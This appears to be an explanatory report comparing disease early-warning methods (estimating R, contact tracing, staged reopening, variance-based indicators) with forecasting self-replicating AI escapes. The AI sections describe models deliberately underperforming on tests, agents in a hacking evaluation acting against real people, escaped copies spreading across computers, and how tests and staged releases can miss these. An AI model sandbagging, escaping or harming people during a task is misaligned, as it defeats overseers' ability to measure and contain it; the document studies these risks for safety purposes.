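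| Length of record | Typical error at R = 0.5 | Typical error at R = 0.9 | Average underestimate of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 5 years | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 years | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Suppose the agency fears a variant that is 50 per cent more transmissible, which would start an epidemic from any R above 0.67. If R is really 0.5, the agency cannot rule out such an epidemic with five years of data, even after correcting the underestimate, because the upper limit, two typical errors above 0.5, is 0.72. With twenty years of data it can, because the upper limit falls to 0.61. With one year of data, the method would often make a dangerous situation look safe.

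Contact tracing can provide an estimate of R much sooner. The average chain has 1/(1−R) cases, so R is one minus the inverse of the average chain size. In the simplest model, 50 complete chains give a typical error of about 0.09 at R = 0.5. Collecting them would take about eight months with one importation every five days. *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence* points out that such methods need many independent outbreaks and well-defined chains, which are often unavailable. Chain sizes also cannot distinguish R from 1/R, so the agency needs other evidence that R is below 1.

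Neither method can keep up with a fast ramp in R, because R changes while the data accumulate. Before a sudden step in R, both methods can show how large a rise would be dangerous, but not when the rise will happen.

### Watching what changes R in a disease

Vaccination records can show a problem years before an outbreak. Don't Forget the Bubbles, a website about children's medicine, reports that 84.3 per cent of children in the UK had received both doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in 2023–24. With R₀ at 17, as in the earlier measles example, R would be about 2.7 if the whole population had that coverage and the vaccine were perfect. Many adults are immune from past infection or earlier vaccination, so the real R was lower. The coverage shows that the risk is growing, but not when R will pass 1.

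Genetic sequencing can reveal a variant whose growth does not show in total case numbers. In the earlier example, a variant with R = 1.2 spread alongside 1,000 cases of an older strain, and the average R took 230 days to reach 1. A laboratory that sequenced 200 cases a week would find about 10 cases of the variant in the first four weeks and about 32 in weeks nine to twelve. The increase would be clear nearly five months before the average R reached 1. The variant would already be spreading locally, so this would be a forecast only for countries it had not yet reached.

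Contact surveys and reopening plans can also give notice of a change. If R is 0.6 and a reopening is likely to raise contacts by half, R should rise to about 0.9, and the agency can calculate this before the reopening causes any infections. Wastewater testing and search-engine trends are less useful for this purpose. Chakraborty, Gao and colleagues (2024) list both as sources of early warning in *An early warning indicator trained on stochastic disease-spreading models with different noises*. However, these sources mainly pick up existing infections, so they could speed up detection after a sudden rise in R without predicting the rise.

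The agency can use these sources only if it knows which causes matter and roughly how each affects R. An agency that tracks vaccination and contacts would still miss a new animal virus. Brett and Rohani therefore recommend combining case data with other work, including sampling animal hosts and studying newly discovered viruses.

### Testing AI models before release

A developer can test a model before anyone outside the company can run it. A more capable model is more likely to pass, so the result gives information about the coming step in R. Counts of escaped copies don't give this information, because copies of the new model have not yet had a chance to escape.

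Separate tests of each stage of replication, such as those in *RepliBench*, can show that only one weak skill is keeping R low. Developers still need a trial of the whole sequence to estimate R.

A failed test is reassuring only if it included enough attempts. Suppose a copy could make five attempts in its lifetime, so that R passes 1 at a success rate of 20 per cent. Fourteen failures in a row would rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. If a copy could make 240 attempts, as in the earlier ten-day example, R would pass 1 at a success rate of 1 in 240, and ruling that out with the same confidence would take 718 failures in a row. Zorz gives a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on the Zero Energy network, so 718 trials at that price would cost about $120,000.

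#### Abilities that a test misses

Testers have to draw out a model's full ability, and a time limit can prevent this. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so with a 40-hour limit, more than half of its successful runs would have counted as failures. According to Zorz, AISI says that better scaffolding, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

Scaffolding can also improve after release. To allow for a speed gain as large as the one from the harness change on ARC-AGI-3, a developer would need a tested R below about 0.27. Repeating the tests after each major scaffolding improvement would catch some later jumps in R, but the developer of an open-weight model could not withdraw the files if a later test gave a worse result.

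A model might also hide its ability. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but by December 2025 it had seen no evidence that they tried to do so unprompted. Testers should therefore not rely on the score alone, especially if a model fails steps it has completed elsewhere.

#### Gaps in testing

AISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that AISI would not be able to test the two companies' new models. In October, the UK's AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). He did not list all the models, and AISI had said in September that no organisation outside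 the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Testing can itself cause an incident. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in a hacking test used their internet access to act against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring, and resumed most testing around the end of September. These precautions seem necessary, but a restricted agent may show less of what it could do outside the test. The Hugging Face attack also began during testing, so a test shortly before release can come too late for escapes during development.

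#### Counting the available computers

Model tests cannot show how many computers a copy could use. A survey could estimate how many machines are reachable, have a known flaw and are powerful enough to run the model. It could also record how quickly owners fix flaws and which cloud providers rent computers without checking customers' identities.

The patch for the flaw that the Slammer worm exploited was about six months old when the worm spread, so a survey of unpatched database servers could have revealed a large vulnerable population beforehand. A survey cannot count machines with a flaw that nobody has found yet, but once it is found, an existing inventory would show how many machines are exposed and whether R might jump.

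### Dividing a large step into smaller ones

A government can reopen schools and workplaces in stages, pausing after each one for long enough to estimate R before deciding whether to continue. The pause has to cover the time the counts take to settle and the time needed to collect enough data. If the next stage would multiply R by f, a cautious rule is to proceed only when the estimate of R plus twice its typical error is below 1/f.

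The next table applies this rule to an infection that lasts ten days. Each stage closes half of the remaining distance between R and 1, so the steps get smaller. The figures use the approximations from the section on measuring the distance and assume that the estimate of R is correct on average.

| R during the pause | R after the next stage | Settling time | Data needed from case counts alone | Traced chains needed instead |
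|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 60 days | 3.9 years | 54 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 120 days | 4.8 years | 114 |
| 0.875 | 0.938 | 240 days | 8.0 years | 241 |

Staged reopening is of little use if the only evidence is the fluctuation in total cases, because no government would wait four years between stages. Tracing makes it more realistic. With one importation a day, the first pause would need just under two months of new chains, plus time for the last ones to end, but the third would still take about eight months. A government might reasonably accept a less certain estimate, or stop at R = 0.875 because going further would bring little benefit.

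Long pauses also prolong the harm that restrictions do to schooling and work. Pausing close to the threshold gives the pathogen more chances to acquire a dangerous mutation. In Antia and colleagues' model, each introduction creates seven times as many of these chances at R = 0.875 as at R = 0.5. Pausing is useful only if the government can detect a bad result and reverse the last stage quickly.

#### Staged release of AI models

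Giving a new AI model to a small group of users first differs from reopening schools in stages because, if an escaped agent has its own copy of the model, its R does not depend on how many people have official access. A smaller release makes an outbreak less likely by reducing the number of escapes (the importation rate), but it does not bring R below 1.

Staging can lower R for agents that depend on the developer's servers. The developer could start with strict limits on running time, requests and tool use, then relax them gradually. If halving the request limit halved copying attempts, R would halve too. The developer could also restore the old limits within minutes if something went wrong.

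The developer would still learn little from a quiet stage. The first pause in the table requires 54 chains of transmission, which for AI would mean 54 real escapes, and no developer should accept that many to estimate R. The data would have to come from contained tests, or from escape attempts that the developer blocked and recorded.

Competitors limit how long a developer can spread out the change. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If each stage lasts seven weeks, the developer has time for two to four stages before an open-weight model of similar ability arrives. Anyone could then run that model without the first developer's limits.

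### Newer statistics

#### Classifiers trained on simulations

Brett and Rohani trained their algorithm on 10,000 simulated series. In half of them R rose to 1 over ten years, and in the other half it had no overall trend. The algorithm's score combines eight statistics but relies mostly on skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation, although the last two were the weakest when used alone.

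For a fast outbreak of bubonic plague in Madagascar in 2017, the algorithm raised an alarm 27 days after the first reported case and about 30 days before the main outbreak. This suggests that the algorithm might help with some fast rises in R, but this is a single example, and the alarm may have come after R passed 1.

The algorithm does not help when the reproduction number rises abruptly. In Puerto Rico, it missed the sudden return of one type of dengue in 2007 because there had been no cases to analyse. Brett and Rohani write that abrupt transitions "cannot conceivably be predicted" from trends in case reports. False alarms are a problem even when change is gradual. Before the 2004 mumps outbreak in England, the algorithm produced so many that users might have stopped paying attention. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the warning.

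More advanced machine learning has the same limits. Chakraborty and colleagues report that an earlier general-purpose classifier did no better than chance on a disease model, so they trained their own on simulated infections in which transmission rose linearly. Training on short ramps might help a classifier use whatever signal remains in them, but no training can help it predict a step whose timing is independent of past cases.

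#### How strongly a disturbance grows at first

Critical slowing down concerns how a disturbance eventually fades. *Transient indicators of tipping points in infectious diseases* (O'Regan, O'Dea and colleagues, 2020) instead examines its early growth, using two measures. Reactivity is the fastest rate at which a small disturbance can begin to grow, and maximum amplification is how large it can become relative to its initial size.

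A disturbance can grow at first even when R is below 1 because it includes changes in the number of susceptible people. Extra infections use up susceptible people, and births replace them slowly, so the total disturbance can increase while the number of infected people falls. Reactivity is the maximum initial growth rate of a disturbance. In a simple model without births, it is about 0.10γ at R = 0.5, 0.40γ at R = 0.9 and 0.50γ at the threshold of R = 1, where γ is the recovery rate.

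Reactivity, the first response to a disturbance, might help when R ramps up quickly, because it depends on the current R and can be measured without waiting for a full recovery. In simulations of measles and whooping cough, indicators based on reactivity reliably sorted case reports by level of vaccine uptake. This doesn't show that they work when R rises within weeks, and they would still need enough visible disturbances to measure. If R jumps in a single step, reactivity stays constant until the jump, so it gives no warning.

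#### Growing fluctuations without a threshold

*Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* (Looker, Rock and Dyson, 2026) shows why a rise in variance can be a false alarm. In one simulated case, R₀ was 0.84, so no epidemic could start, and 10 per cent of the population was infected at the beginning. Variance across the simulations rose at first, although the infection was dying out.

All the runs in that example started with the same numbers, so chance differences between them could only grow at first. The simplest model behaves the same way. If infections last 14 days and R is about 0.76 after allowing for existing immunity, the variance rises for about 40 days before it falls. In practice, a large imported cluster could cause a similar rise without any change in R.

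False alarms can also occur after a real epidemic. With R₀ at 4, the theory predicted a second, smaller peak in variance when disturbances should have been fading. Looker and colleagues suggest that effects like this help explain why early warning signals performed so differently from one COVID-19 wave to another.

They see these patterns as potentially useful for anticipating waves and peaks, and their work may help analysts interpret variance while case counts are changing quickly. It does not provide a warning before a sudden jump in R. When R rises quickly but not all at once, analysts still have to separate the effect of rising R from changes that would have happened anyway. This is difficult with a single series because, away from a settled state, its average over time no longer matches the average across many similar outbreaks.
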